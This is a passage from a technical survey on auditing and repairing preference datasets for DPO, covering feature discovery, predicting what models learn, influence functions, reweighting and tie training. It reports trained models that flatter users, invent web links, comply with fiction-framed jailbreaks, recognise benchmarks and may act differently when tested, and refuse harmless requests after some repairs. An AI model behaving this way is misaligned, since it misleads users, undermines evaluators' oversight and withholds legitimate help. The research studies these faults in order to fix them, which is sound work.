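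Clifford and colleagues then had an LLM rewrite weak principles using examples of their successes and failures. The LLM judge's agreement with the majority vote rose to 78%, but its accuracy in predicting the original labels rose by only about one point, to 65.5%. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) also improved on the original method, but found that datasets with very subtle differences between answers remained difficult.

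### Other ways to find features

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds features without using the labels. An LLM compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. The method removes near-duplicates and rare features, then builds a list by repeatedly adding the feature whose description most helps a language model predict the texts, as measured by perplexity.

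Bravansky and colleagues then tested whether the features could predict human preferences. GPT-4 scored answers on each feature, and a regression weighted the scores. On HH-RLHF, 50 automatic features predicted preferences with 68.1% accuracy, slightly below the 68.9% from 14 expert-written features. On Reddit data, the automatic features did better, at 67.9% against 65.9% for the expert-written ones.

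This helps an audit because raters' biases can't influence which features the method proposes. But the method can miss a rare feature that strongly affects the label, because such a feature does little to help predict the texts. In this test, the method also used only preferred answers, so it could easily have missed a feature found mainly in rejected ones.

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), LLM judges compare items in pairs and give their reasons, which a statistical model combines. This method recovered features significantly better than asking one LLM for them directly, even when that LLM was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

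### Features that nobody can name

All these methods describe features in words, but much of what predicts a label may be hard to describe. Wedgwood and colleagues measured this with 27,734 pairs labelled by LLM judges. They compared sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied each method to the differences between embeddings and, separately, to the inner layer of a neural network trained to predict the judge's choice. Each of the four combinations produced 32 features. The table shows how many of these had a description that passed a fidelity test, and how well all 32 together predicted GPT-5.1's choices.

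| Method | Features with a reliable description | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63 |
| Sparse autoencoder on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61 |
| PCA on the trained network | 0 to 4 | 0.81 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the trained network | 4 to 6 | 0.81 |

An LLM couldn't describe most of the features that predicted best, so an auditor who reads only the features with good descriptions could miss most of what determines the labels. The trained network also had access to the prompt, which may explain part of its advantage.

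Adding more descriptions doesn't necessarily help. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict upvotes for short stories on Reddit from written criteria. The AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and they estimated it would level off at 0.668. A model trained on the stories themselves reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after they removed the influence of spurious features. The low share that WIMHF explained on HH-RLHF suggests a similar gap can exist for preferences between chatbot answers, although these may be easier to put into words than taste in fiction.

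Even an accepted description may not match its feature closely. WIMHF's average fidelity was 0.33, a correlation at which the description accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with high, middling and low values of the feature.

Reading the pairs can also change the explanation for a preference. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Judging from the pairs, these answers appear to have lost because they brought up sustainability when it wasn't relevant, such as when users asked for outfits for a formal event or help building a website. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. The labels were reasonable for those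 prompts, but a model trained on them could learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it.

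## Does an audit predict what the model will learn?

An audit can show that the labels favour a feature, but a model trained on them with DPO may amplify that preference or barely learn it. Finding out which requires making predictions from a dataset, training a model on it and comparing the predictions with what the model learned. Bhalla and colleagues did this in June 2026 with the 259,922 pairs of Dolci, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been through SFT. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's summary of the study, *Predictive Data Debugging*, also advertises a product built on the method, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

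Like WIMHF, the method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features. But its input is the model's own activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads each token of a prompt or answer. Goodfire argues that these activations show which concepts the model could learn from a pair, whereas an LLM that reads the dataset has to guess. Many of the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features are nearly the same, so the researchers grouped related ones.

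### Two views of the same pairs

One view of the data starts with the pairs whose prompts most strongly express certain features, such as those active in requests for taboo fiction. The method then finds which answer features distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones more in these pairs than elsewhere. This can show whether refusals are preferred when a request is dangerous or when someone wants harmless advice, two cases that an overall count of refusals would mix.

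The other view starts from a group of answer features and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it. To define these parts, the researchers sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the features present in either answer, regardless of which answer won. The same cluster can therefore contain pairs in which a refusal beat a graphic story and pairs in which the story won. If they had clustered by the difference between winner and loser, the method itself would have guaranteed that every cluster showed a preference.

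Each pair then gets a score u for the group. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens of the chosen answer but not of the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The score u is the average over the group's features. For a cluster B, the method computes

Δ = (average u inside B) − (average u outside B)

The subtraction removes any skew that is uniform across the dataset. Suppose chosen answers are generally longer and so activate more features, which gives some group an average score of 0.05 everywhere. A cluster with a score of 0.05 then has Δ = 0, while one with a score of 0.25 has Δ = 0.20. But if the length difference is unusually large in the second cluster, some of the 0.20 still comes from length. A feature that the labels favour equally in every cluster also has a Δ of about zero, so an auditor should look at the uncorrected averages too.

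The 814 groups of features and 512 clusters form more than 400,000 combinations, and many will look important by chance. The researchers kept only those for which Δ had the same sign in both halves of the data. About half of all combinations would pass this check by chance, so it helps that the researchers also ranked those that passed by the smaller of their effects in the two halves.

### How well the predictions matched

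To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed. The feature-based view's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), compared with 58% for the prompt-based view (R² = 0.58).

Prompt clusters are harder to predict from because they often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. An average over so few pairs is less precise, and they have little influence on training, while all the other pairs are changing the same weights. A real preference in a small cluster's labels can therefore have no visible effect on the model.

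An R² of 0.9 is good evidence that DPO moved broad features in the direction the labels favoured. But the test prompts came from the training data, so the figure doesn't show whether the predictions hold for new kinds of prompts. The same autoencoder measured both the predicted and the observed changes, so any change it can't represent would be missing from both. The figure is also for only one model and one dataset. In many Dolci pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model and the rejected one from a tiny model, so winners and losers may differ more consistently than they do in data labelled by people.

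### Unwanted behaviours in Dolci

The feature-based view showed pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests were jailbreaks presented as fiction, such as a role-play in which a rogue AI has to find a drug dealer. After DPO, the model gave harmful answers more often on standard safety tests.

The prompt-based view found four narrower behaviours, and the researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each:

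- **Physics sycophancy**: the chosen answers praise the user's confused physics question as profound. The test prompts contained nonsense equations, and GPT-5.5 rated the praise in each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Invented links**: asked for resources on a sensitive topic, the model gives web addresses that don't exist. The test counted the addresses that failed to load.
- **Benchmark recognition**: the model names a benchmark from a description with the name removed. A model that recognises a test may not behave normally during it.
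- **Odd fan fiction**: characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers write the scene and the rejected ones decline. GPT-5.5 rated the answers for typical elements of these stories.

All of these became more common after DPO. Few people would think to test for the last one, which is a strong argument for this kind of audit. But the researchers followed up the most striking clusters, so the results don't show how often the predictions are right overall.

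Overall sycophancy hardly changed. The SFT model already scored high on a set of 15 tests, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy arises before preference training. But an average over 15 tests could hide a large change in one of them, such as the increase Blank and colleagues found in how often Olmo 3 gives in to an objection.

### Four ways to stop a feature from being learned

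Bhalla and colleagues then compared four methods meant to prevent the unwanted changes. All four reduce how much of a preference the model has to fit by learning the unwanted feature.

Filtering removes the pairs in which the feature seems to explain the label. Token filtering removes only the tokens that express the feature, such as the symbols for bold text.

Reward shaping changes the loss to

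−log σ( margin + λ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) )

where s scores how strongly an answer expresses the feature. R-DPO has the same form, with length as the score, so here too the model learns less from pairs in which the feature wins and more from pairs in which it loses. Filtering can at most remove a preference from the data, but reward shaping with a large λ can reverse it. A negative λ strengthens a feature that the developer wants, such as refusal of harmful requests.

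Activation steering makes the feature more likely during training by adding a vector to the model's activations. The reference model runs without the vector, so the margin is already positive for pairs in which the response with the feature is preferred, and the model learns less from them. After training, the developer removes the vector.

Inoculation prompting does the same thing with words. During training, the prompt includes an instruction to produce the unwanted feature, such as using plenty of emoji. Only the model being trained receives this instruction. It can then learn to associate the emoji with the instruction rather than with good answers in general. The instruction is absent in normal use.

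As a first test, the researchers planted traits in about 5% of the SFT answers and 5% of the preference pairs. One trait was mentioning goblins, and the trained model mentioned them in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. All four methods reduced the planted traits, although token filtering was less reliable for traits that affect a whole text, such as formality.

### Results for formatting and safeguards

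The formatting experiments targeted bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes, one at a time. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, bringing formatting close to its level before DPO with little loss on benchmarks. But suppressing one format usually suppressed the others too, because many of the scores measured something like "heavy formatting" in general. Scores from single autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted format less.

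The safeguard experiments covered four models, the largest of which used Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of harmful answers on safety tests, then the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs filtered out | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
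| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

DPO made every model more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. Reward shaping gave the fewest harmful answers, and Bhalla and colleagues consider it the best method. However, three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO. Filtering did at least as well as SFT on both measures for all four models. Both methods kept average accuracy on general benchmarks within about a point of ordinary DPO. (For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, which flatters both methods somewhat.)

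Activation steering worked less well in most cases. Training with it could weaken the model's internal representation of refusal, apparently because the model learned to compensate for the added vector. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve safeguards, and the researchers dropped it from these experiments.

### Results for the rarer behaviours

The next table gives the best result that any method achieved for each rare behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. Lower is better throughout.

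| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for nonsense physics (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80, reward shaping |
| Invented links (count) | 37 | 412 | 354, filtering |
| Benchmarks recognised | 8% | 25% | 23%, reward shaping |
| Fan-fiction elements (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83, filtering |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it reversed just 15% of the increase. The researchers had removed all 9,732 pairs in which a search found a web address in the chosen answer, so most of the increase probably came from other pairs, perhaps ones that reward detailed, authoritative-looking answers. Removing the whole cluster of fan-fiction prompts, or of benchmark prompts, didn't help at all. The SFT data also contained a much larger cluster of fan-fiction prompts, and other DPO pairs may have strengthened what the model had learned from it.

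So an audit can predict a behaviour correctly without finding most of the pairs that cause it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Preference training changed which brands Olmo 3 recommends, but a search of its 260,000 DPO pairs found almost no brand recommendations. The brand the model picks came first in three chosen answers and one rejected answer. The search could have missed indirect associations, but an auditor reading the pairs would have had little reason to expect any change.

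Bhalla and colleagues blame the weak results on sparse data and on overlap between concepts. Physics sycophancy, for example, is hard to separate from general politeness. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They used reward shaping to encourage a poetic style in only the 6,400 or so creative-writing pairs. The model's rating on a creative-writing benchmark rose by 40 Elo points, with no loss in reasoning, and its other answers stayed nearly the same. A clearly defined behaviour with thousands of relevant pairs seems much easier to control.

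### Starting from the behaviour instead

Other recent work starts with a behaviour that a trained model already shows and looks for its source. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), for instance, examines models that reject true statements. Removing the examples responsible reduced the problem, as did adding examples that accept true statements.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) is the closest comparison, though it is not fully independent because Aranguri also worked on the Dolci study. Xiao and Aranguri found that DPO had made OLMo 2 7B more likely to comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. On such prompts, 7.6% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO.

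To find the cause, they subtracted the average activations for a refusal from those for a harmful answer to get a vector for the change in behaviour. They computed a similar vector for each of the 378,341 training pairs, using the chosen and rejected answers, and ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors aligned with the behaviour vector. They then removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the training. The table compares this ranking with others.

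| Ranking method | Cost | Harmful answers, 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Similar activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Similar gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| LLM judge of toxicity | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Removing particular pairs changed a particular behaviour, which is more direct evidence of cause than a correlation between predicted and observed changes, but it covers only one behaviour in one family of models. The last row is the most relevant to an audit before training, because the judge only compared the toxicity of the two answers in each pair and didn't need a trained model. Removing the 3,000 pairs it ranked highest cut harmful answers by more than half. A simple audit could therefore have prevented many of these answers, even if nobody had predicted that a word limit would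 trigger them.

Both studies used models from Ai2, the institute behind Dolci and Olmo. Ai2 (2026) explains that the work required the individual preference pairs, the checkpoints from before and after DPO, and the training recipe. According to Xiao and Aranguri, no other recent and competitive open model comes with all of these, which is one reason the evidence is so narrow.

### Influence functions

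The gradient method in the table is based on influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Let φ measure the behaviour, for example the log-probability of a sycophantic answer. For a DPO pair, the influence is

β · σ(−margin) · ∇φ · H⁻¹( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

The last bracket is the direction in which the pair pushes the model's weights, and ∇φ is the direction that increases the behaviour. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss, and many approximations leave it out. Without it, the formula compares the pair's DPO training step with the direction of the behaviour. A positive result means the pair strengthens the behaviour. The estimate is for a small change at one point in training, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing thousands of pairs.

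*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies influence functions to the DPO loss, but uses them to select helpful pairs, not to predict behaviours. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses them to remove noisy pairs from reward-model training data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) comes closer to an audit. Researchers flipped labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to imitate raters who favour long or sycophantic answers, and influence functions found the biased labels better than the other methods tested. However, an auditor needs a suitable set of validation examples for each bias, and so has to suspect the bias first.

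Influence functions also tend to pick training examples that share wording with the test example. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by measuring influence on an internal direction that represents a concept, such as sycophancy. They also derive a shortcut that only measures how strongly each training example activates that direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, versus 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, and often ranked the examples about as well. Xiao and Aranguri's activation ranking is similar but works on pairs. Kowal and colleagues tested their shortcut on supervised fine-tuning, mostly with datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad. Faults in a real preference dataset are likely to be rarer and harder to separate.

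## How can faulty pairs be repaired, and what does the repair cost?

A developer who finds a fault in a preference dataset can change the loss, as length penalties and reward shaping do, or keep standard DPO and change the pairs. The simplest changes to the pairs are dropping some or flipping their labels. Others are balancing a feature between chosen and rejected answers, or adding pairs that counteract it. Any of these changes can introduce a new fault, and most of the evidence about them comes from reward models. The main exception is tie training, which researchers have tested with DPO.

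### Dropping pairs and flipping labels

Dropping a pair makes sense when it contains no usable comparison. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) prepared the Skywork preference data for *Patterning in Practice*, their software truncated long texts, which left 2,504 of the 77,012 pairs with two identical answers. They dropped those pairs.

Whether to keep, drop or flip labels that may be reversed depends on the share q that is wrong. Per pair, keeping them all gives a surplus of 1 − 2q correct labels over wrong ones, dropping them gives 0, and flipping them gives 2q − 1. So flipping helps only if more than half of the labels are wrong, and if fewer than half are wrong, dropping them removes more correct labels than wrong ones.

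In the HH-RLHF audit by Song, Watson and colleagues, an LLM found fault with 32.4% of the flagged pairs. Even if all of these had reversed labels, flipping every flagged pair would correct about 32 labels in every 100 and make the other 68 wrong, so someone has to confirm each error before flipping the label. If both answers are poor, dropping the pair is safer, because flipping its label would train the model to prefer the other poor answer.

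### Curating 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs, dropping some and flipping others. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs they kept.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, people checked some of the labels, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by LLMs and tested it on the pairs that people had checked. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to the checked ones, retrieving more where the reward model gave the human label a lower probability p. They retrieved eight similar pairs if p was at most 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair with p = 0.6 brought in four. LLMs labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked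 pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage needed no people. A pair stayed in if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label; otherwise, LLMs decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, also filtered the pairs. The researchers later flipped the labels of discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the discarded labels had probably been the wrong way round.

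Quantity alone did not help. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to beat the model trained on the initial set. In tests of a single round, filtering by LLMs alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The working conditions of the human annotators also mattered:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Initial set only | 71.0 |
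| Annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Annotators also saw notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
| Annotators also had search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

So the most valuable part of the process also took the most labor. The automatic stage is riskier because it keeps labels that match a model's prediction. It will therefore keep a bias that all the raters share, and it may reject a sincere minority preference. These scores measure reward models, so they don't show whether the curated pairs would cause likelihood displacement in DPO.

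### Why balancing a feature can reverse the bias

If chosen answers are longer than rejected ones, a developer can drop pairs until the longer answer wins half the time. Balancing a feature this way works when the feature is unrelated to quality, but overcorrects when the two are correlated. This overcorrection is the correlation leakage that gave a spurious feature a weight of −0.40 in the log-linear model.

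In the earlier example of an audit of 1,000 pairs, the longer answer won 430 of the 600 pairs with markedly different lengths. To balance wins by longer and shorter answers, the developer drops 260 of those 430 pairs at random.

| Correctness | Longer answer won, before | Longer answer won, after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer more correct | 200 of 220 (91%) | 79 of 99 (80%) |
| Equally correct | 222 of 350 (63%) | 88 of 216 (41%) |
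| Shorter answer more correct | 8 of 30 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| All | 430 of 600 (72%) | 170 of 340 (50%) |

Length no longer predicts the winner overall, but between equally correct answers the labels now favour the shorter one. It would be better to drop 94 of the equally correct pairs that the longer answer won. Longer and shorter answers would then win 128 of these pairs each, and all the other pairs would stay unchanged. The longer answer would still win 66% of all the pairs, mostly because it was more often the correct one. The drawback is that someone has to grade every answer for correctness.

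### Giving every pair its own weight

Dropping a pair gives it a weight of 0 in training, and duplicating it gives it a weight of 2. Wang and colleagues use a method called patterning to choose weights for all pairs at once, based on each pair's measured effect on a reward model's bias.

The RM-Bench benchmark measures style bias in reward models and has three parts. In the Easy part, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the Normal part, the two answers match in style, and in the Hard part, the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

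To find the pairs responsible, the researchers sample many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model that still fit the training data well. They then compute a "susceptibility" for each pair and each part of the benchmark:

susceptibility = −Cov( loss on the benchmark part, loss on the pair − average training loss )

The covariance is calculated across the copies. If copies that do better on a pair also tend to do better on Hard, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The researchers choose how they want each loss to change, here up for Easy and down for Normal and Hard. They solve for the smallest changes in the weights that should have this effect. If a weight comes out negative, they flip the pair's label.

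The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B reward models trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs, averaged over five runs. The method in the last row sets a separate target for each part of the benchmark in each of five subject areas. RewardBench 2 is a more general test.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
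| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the repair sharply reduced accuracy on one kind of request. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the right response is to help. On the Easy versions of these, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which raters had rightly preferred an answer to a short refusal, and the answer was at least twice as long. To correct for style, Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and flipped the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers reset these weights to 1, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, and the gain on Hard remained.

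Correcting for length alone was worse. In a single run, the researchers set the weights by length, at a strength based on patterning's weights. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, and the RewardBench 2 score fell from 74.0% to 64.6%. They did not tune the strength, so a milder correction might have done less harm.

Patterning takes a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each set of weights then needs a full training run. The weights can be reused to some extent. They raised RM-Bench Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither test is independent. The researchers didn't train a language model on the weighted pairs, with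 DPO or any other method.

### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) add new pairs instead of reweighting old ones. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B while keeping A's content. If the reward model now prefers B, the researchers conclude that A won because of its length, and they add a pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also add pairs in which A beats a same-length version of itself with worse content, so that length can't help predict the winner.

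The repair started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had been preferred, and produced about 945,000 rewritten comparisons. A pair counted as biased if more than half of its length rewrites reversed the reward model's choice, which happened for 47% of pairs. The final training set had 412,286 pairs.

Retraining made the 3-billion-parameter reward model much less biased towards length. On Chatbot Arena votes won by a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so this result shows that the model lost its preference for length, but not that it could recognise the better answer. Its accuracy on the original RewardBench was also close to guessing before and after retraining (48.6% and 50.6%), so it is hard to tell whether the repair did any harm.

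Reinforcement learning gave more encouraging results. The language model trained with the retrained reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than the one trained with the original, yet its win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%. Kim and colleagues did not test their pairs with DPO.

The method depends on shortening A without losing content. If the shorter version leaves out an important caveat, B may be the better answer, and the reversal then doesn't show that length decided the original label. A classifier checked that the content was preserved, but it could have missed small losses. The rewritten pairs also probably train the model mostly against length, since the longer answer had won in all the original pairs. Like other counter-examples, they can overcorrect and teach the model to prefer short answers.

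### Why a tie pushes only on spurious features

Ties avoid this problem because they stop having an effect once the model is neutral. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed adding ties to DPO data in their paper on spurious correlations. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) works out what each tie does.

A tie consists of two equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, such as the same advice with and without bullet points. DPO needs a winner, so a coin flip decides the label. In the log-linear model, a training step changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two answers' features. The core features are the same in both answers, so the step can't change the core weights. If d is the difference in the spurious features, the margin is m = w_s · d. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss and its gradient with respect to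 the spurious weights are

loss = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)
gradient = ½ tanh(m/2) · d

The function tanh(m/2) equals σ(m) − σ(−m), so it is 0 when the margin m is 0 and approaches 1 as m grows. The table shows this for a model that favours the answer with bullet points. The first two columns of pushes are the usual DPO gradient weights.

| Margin in favour of bullets | Push towards bullets if they win the coin flip | Push away if they lose | Average push away |
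|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

DPO updates the model more when a label contradicts it than when a label confirms it, so random labels on tied pairs push the margin back towards zero. Once the margin is zero, each random label still moves the model slightly, but the two possible updates are equal and opposite, so they cancel on average over many ties.

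The formula for the spurious weight shows how many ties this takes. Ties increase S_ss but leave μ_c, μ_s and S_cs unchanged. In an earlier example, with μ_c = 0.3, μ_s = 0.25 and S_cs = 0.5, the core weight was 0.47 and the spurious weight was 0.27. Adding one tie for every ordinary pair, with the same average squared difference, raises S_ss from 1 to 2, which lowers the spurious weight to 0.11 and raises the core weight to 0.54. With three ties per ordinary pair, the spurious weight is 0.05 and the core weight is 0.57. More ties bring the spurious weight closer to zero but never make it negative.

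All this assumes that the two answers are equally good. If removing the bullet points also removes a step from the advice, the model learns from the ties that the step doesn't matter. Ties between naturally similar answers, such as the close translations that Chen, Yang and colleagues used, are riskier for this reason. RRM, a method for reward models, treats two answers written for other prompts as a tie. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not cover RRM, because such answers usually differ in content as well as style.

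### Choosing the most useful ties

Since a tie with zero margin has no effect, a developer can save computing time by choosing ties carefully. Moya and colleagues measure a model's reliance on spurious features by its spurious energy E, the average of (w_s · Δφ_s)² over the original pairs. A tie's influence score is the predicted fall in E from adding it:

A = (1/2N) · tanh(m/2) · ( ∇E · K⁻¹d )

Here N is the number of original pairs, ∇E is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and K is the curvature of the DPO loss in the spurious weights once the core weights have readjusted. The factor tanh(m/2) is the strength of the tie's push, and the last factor shows whether that push is in a useful direction. A score can be negative, because a tie between answers that differ in several spurious features may reduce the model's reliance on one and increase it on another. For small additions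 the scores add up, so the best k ties are those with the highest scores. In a simulation with known features, the scores predicted the change in energy with an error of 4.2%.

In real language models, the spurious features aren't known in advance, and the curvature takes a lot of computation to estimate. A rule that needs less computation is to train once with DPO on the ordinary pairs, then pick the ties to which this model gives the largest margins, positive or negative. Finding the margins only requires running the trained model and the reference model on each tie. The average influence of ties with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so ties with a margin of 2 have about three times as much influence on average as ties with a margin of 1. The proof assumes a log-linear model, and ties whose differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as the spurious differences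 in the original pairs.

The researchers tested both rules by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One was a version of the earlier hotel task, with seven irrelevant details that usually tracked quality. To make a tie, they copied these details from another hotel. The other used real pairs in which the safe answer was always preferred to the unsafe one. They usually inserted more blue diamond emoji into the safe answer, and made a tie by removing the emoji. The table shows how often the trained model gave the better answer the higher implicit reward when the details or emoji no longer indicated which answer was better.

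| Ties added | Hotels | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 84.0% |

Choosing by influence score gave 93.1% on hotels and 79.5% on emoji, so the rule that needs less compute did about as well as the one that needs more. In a single run with Qwen3-4B, the selected ties also did better than random ones.

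Using all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on emoji pairs like those in the training data, where the spurious feature was still informative. There was no such loss on hotels.

Whether to retrain from the start or continue training the faulty model depends partly on the number of ties. The researchers tested both approaches on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. With 100 selected ties, continuing gave higher accuracy (67.3% against 55.9% on hotels, and 61.3% against 50.3% on emoji). With all 2,000 ties, retraining from the start gave higher accuracy (95.3% against 80.2% on hotels, and 75.5% against 66.8% on emoji).

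But continuing to train the faulty model did not make it less sensitive to the spurious features. The researchers measured this sensitivity by the average squared margin on held-out ties. For emoji, it was 20.7 before the repair, 0.7 after a fresh run with all the ties, and 24.7 after continued training. Accuracy improved with both methods, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the feature.

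These are good results for DPO, but they come from tasks where the researchers had planted the spurious features themselves. The tests also measured how the model ranks given answers, not what it writes.

### When the pressure moves to another feature

In ordinary data, a repair may correct for one spurious feature and miss another that correlates with it. Suppose length and confident tone are both spurious. For each, the difference between winner and loser averages 0.2 and its square averages 1, and the product of the two differences averages 0.5. The log-linear model then gives each feature a weight of 0.27. If a repair holds the length weight at zero, the tone weight rises to 0.40, because tone now predicts some of the labels that length used to predict. Ties that vary only in length have the same effect. In the hotel task, each tie changed all seven spurious details at once, which avoids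 the problem if no spurious detail was left out.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found something similar in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which consists of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also predicted correctness less well (AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

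One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. The loss of accuracy might also come partly from the shorter answers themselves rather than a shift towards confidence. Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had behaved badly, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length could favour them.

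The researchers also retested two published corrections for reward models by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. On AlpacaEval, one correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction.

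Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on the reference model, which determines what the trained model is likely to write. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend testing each repair with at least two reference models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in newly generated answers. Their experiments used reinforcement learning or selection among sampled answers, so they don't show how often substitution happens with DPO, though the theory extends to DPO's implicit rewards.

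### Matching the repair to the fault

Rerunning the audit on the repaired pairs shows only that the data changed as intended, so the checks below mainly test the retrained model.

| Fault | Repair | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No usable comparison, such as identical answers | Drop the pairs | Performance on the kinds of prompt that lost most pairs |
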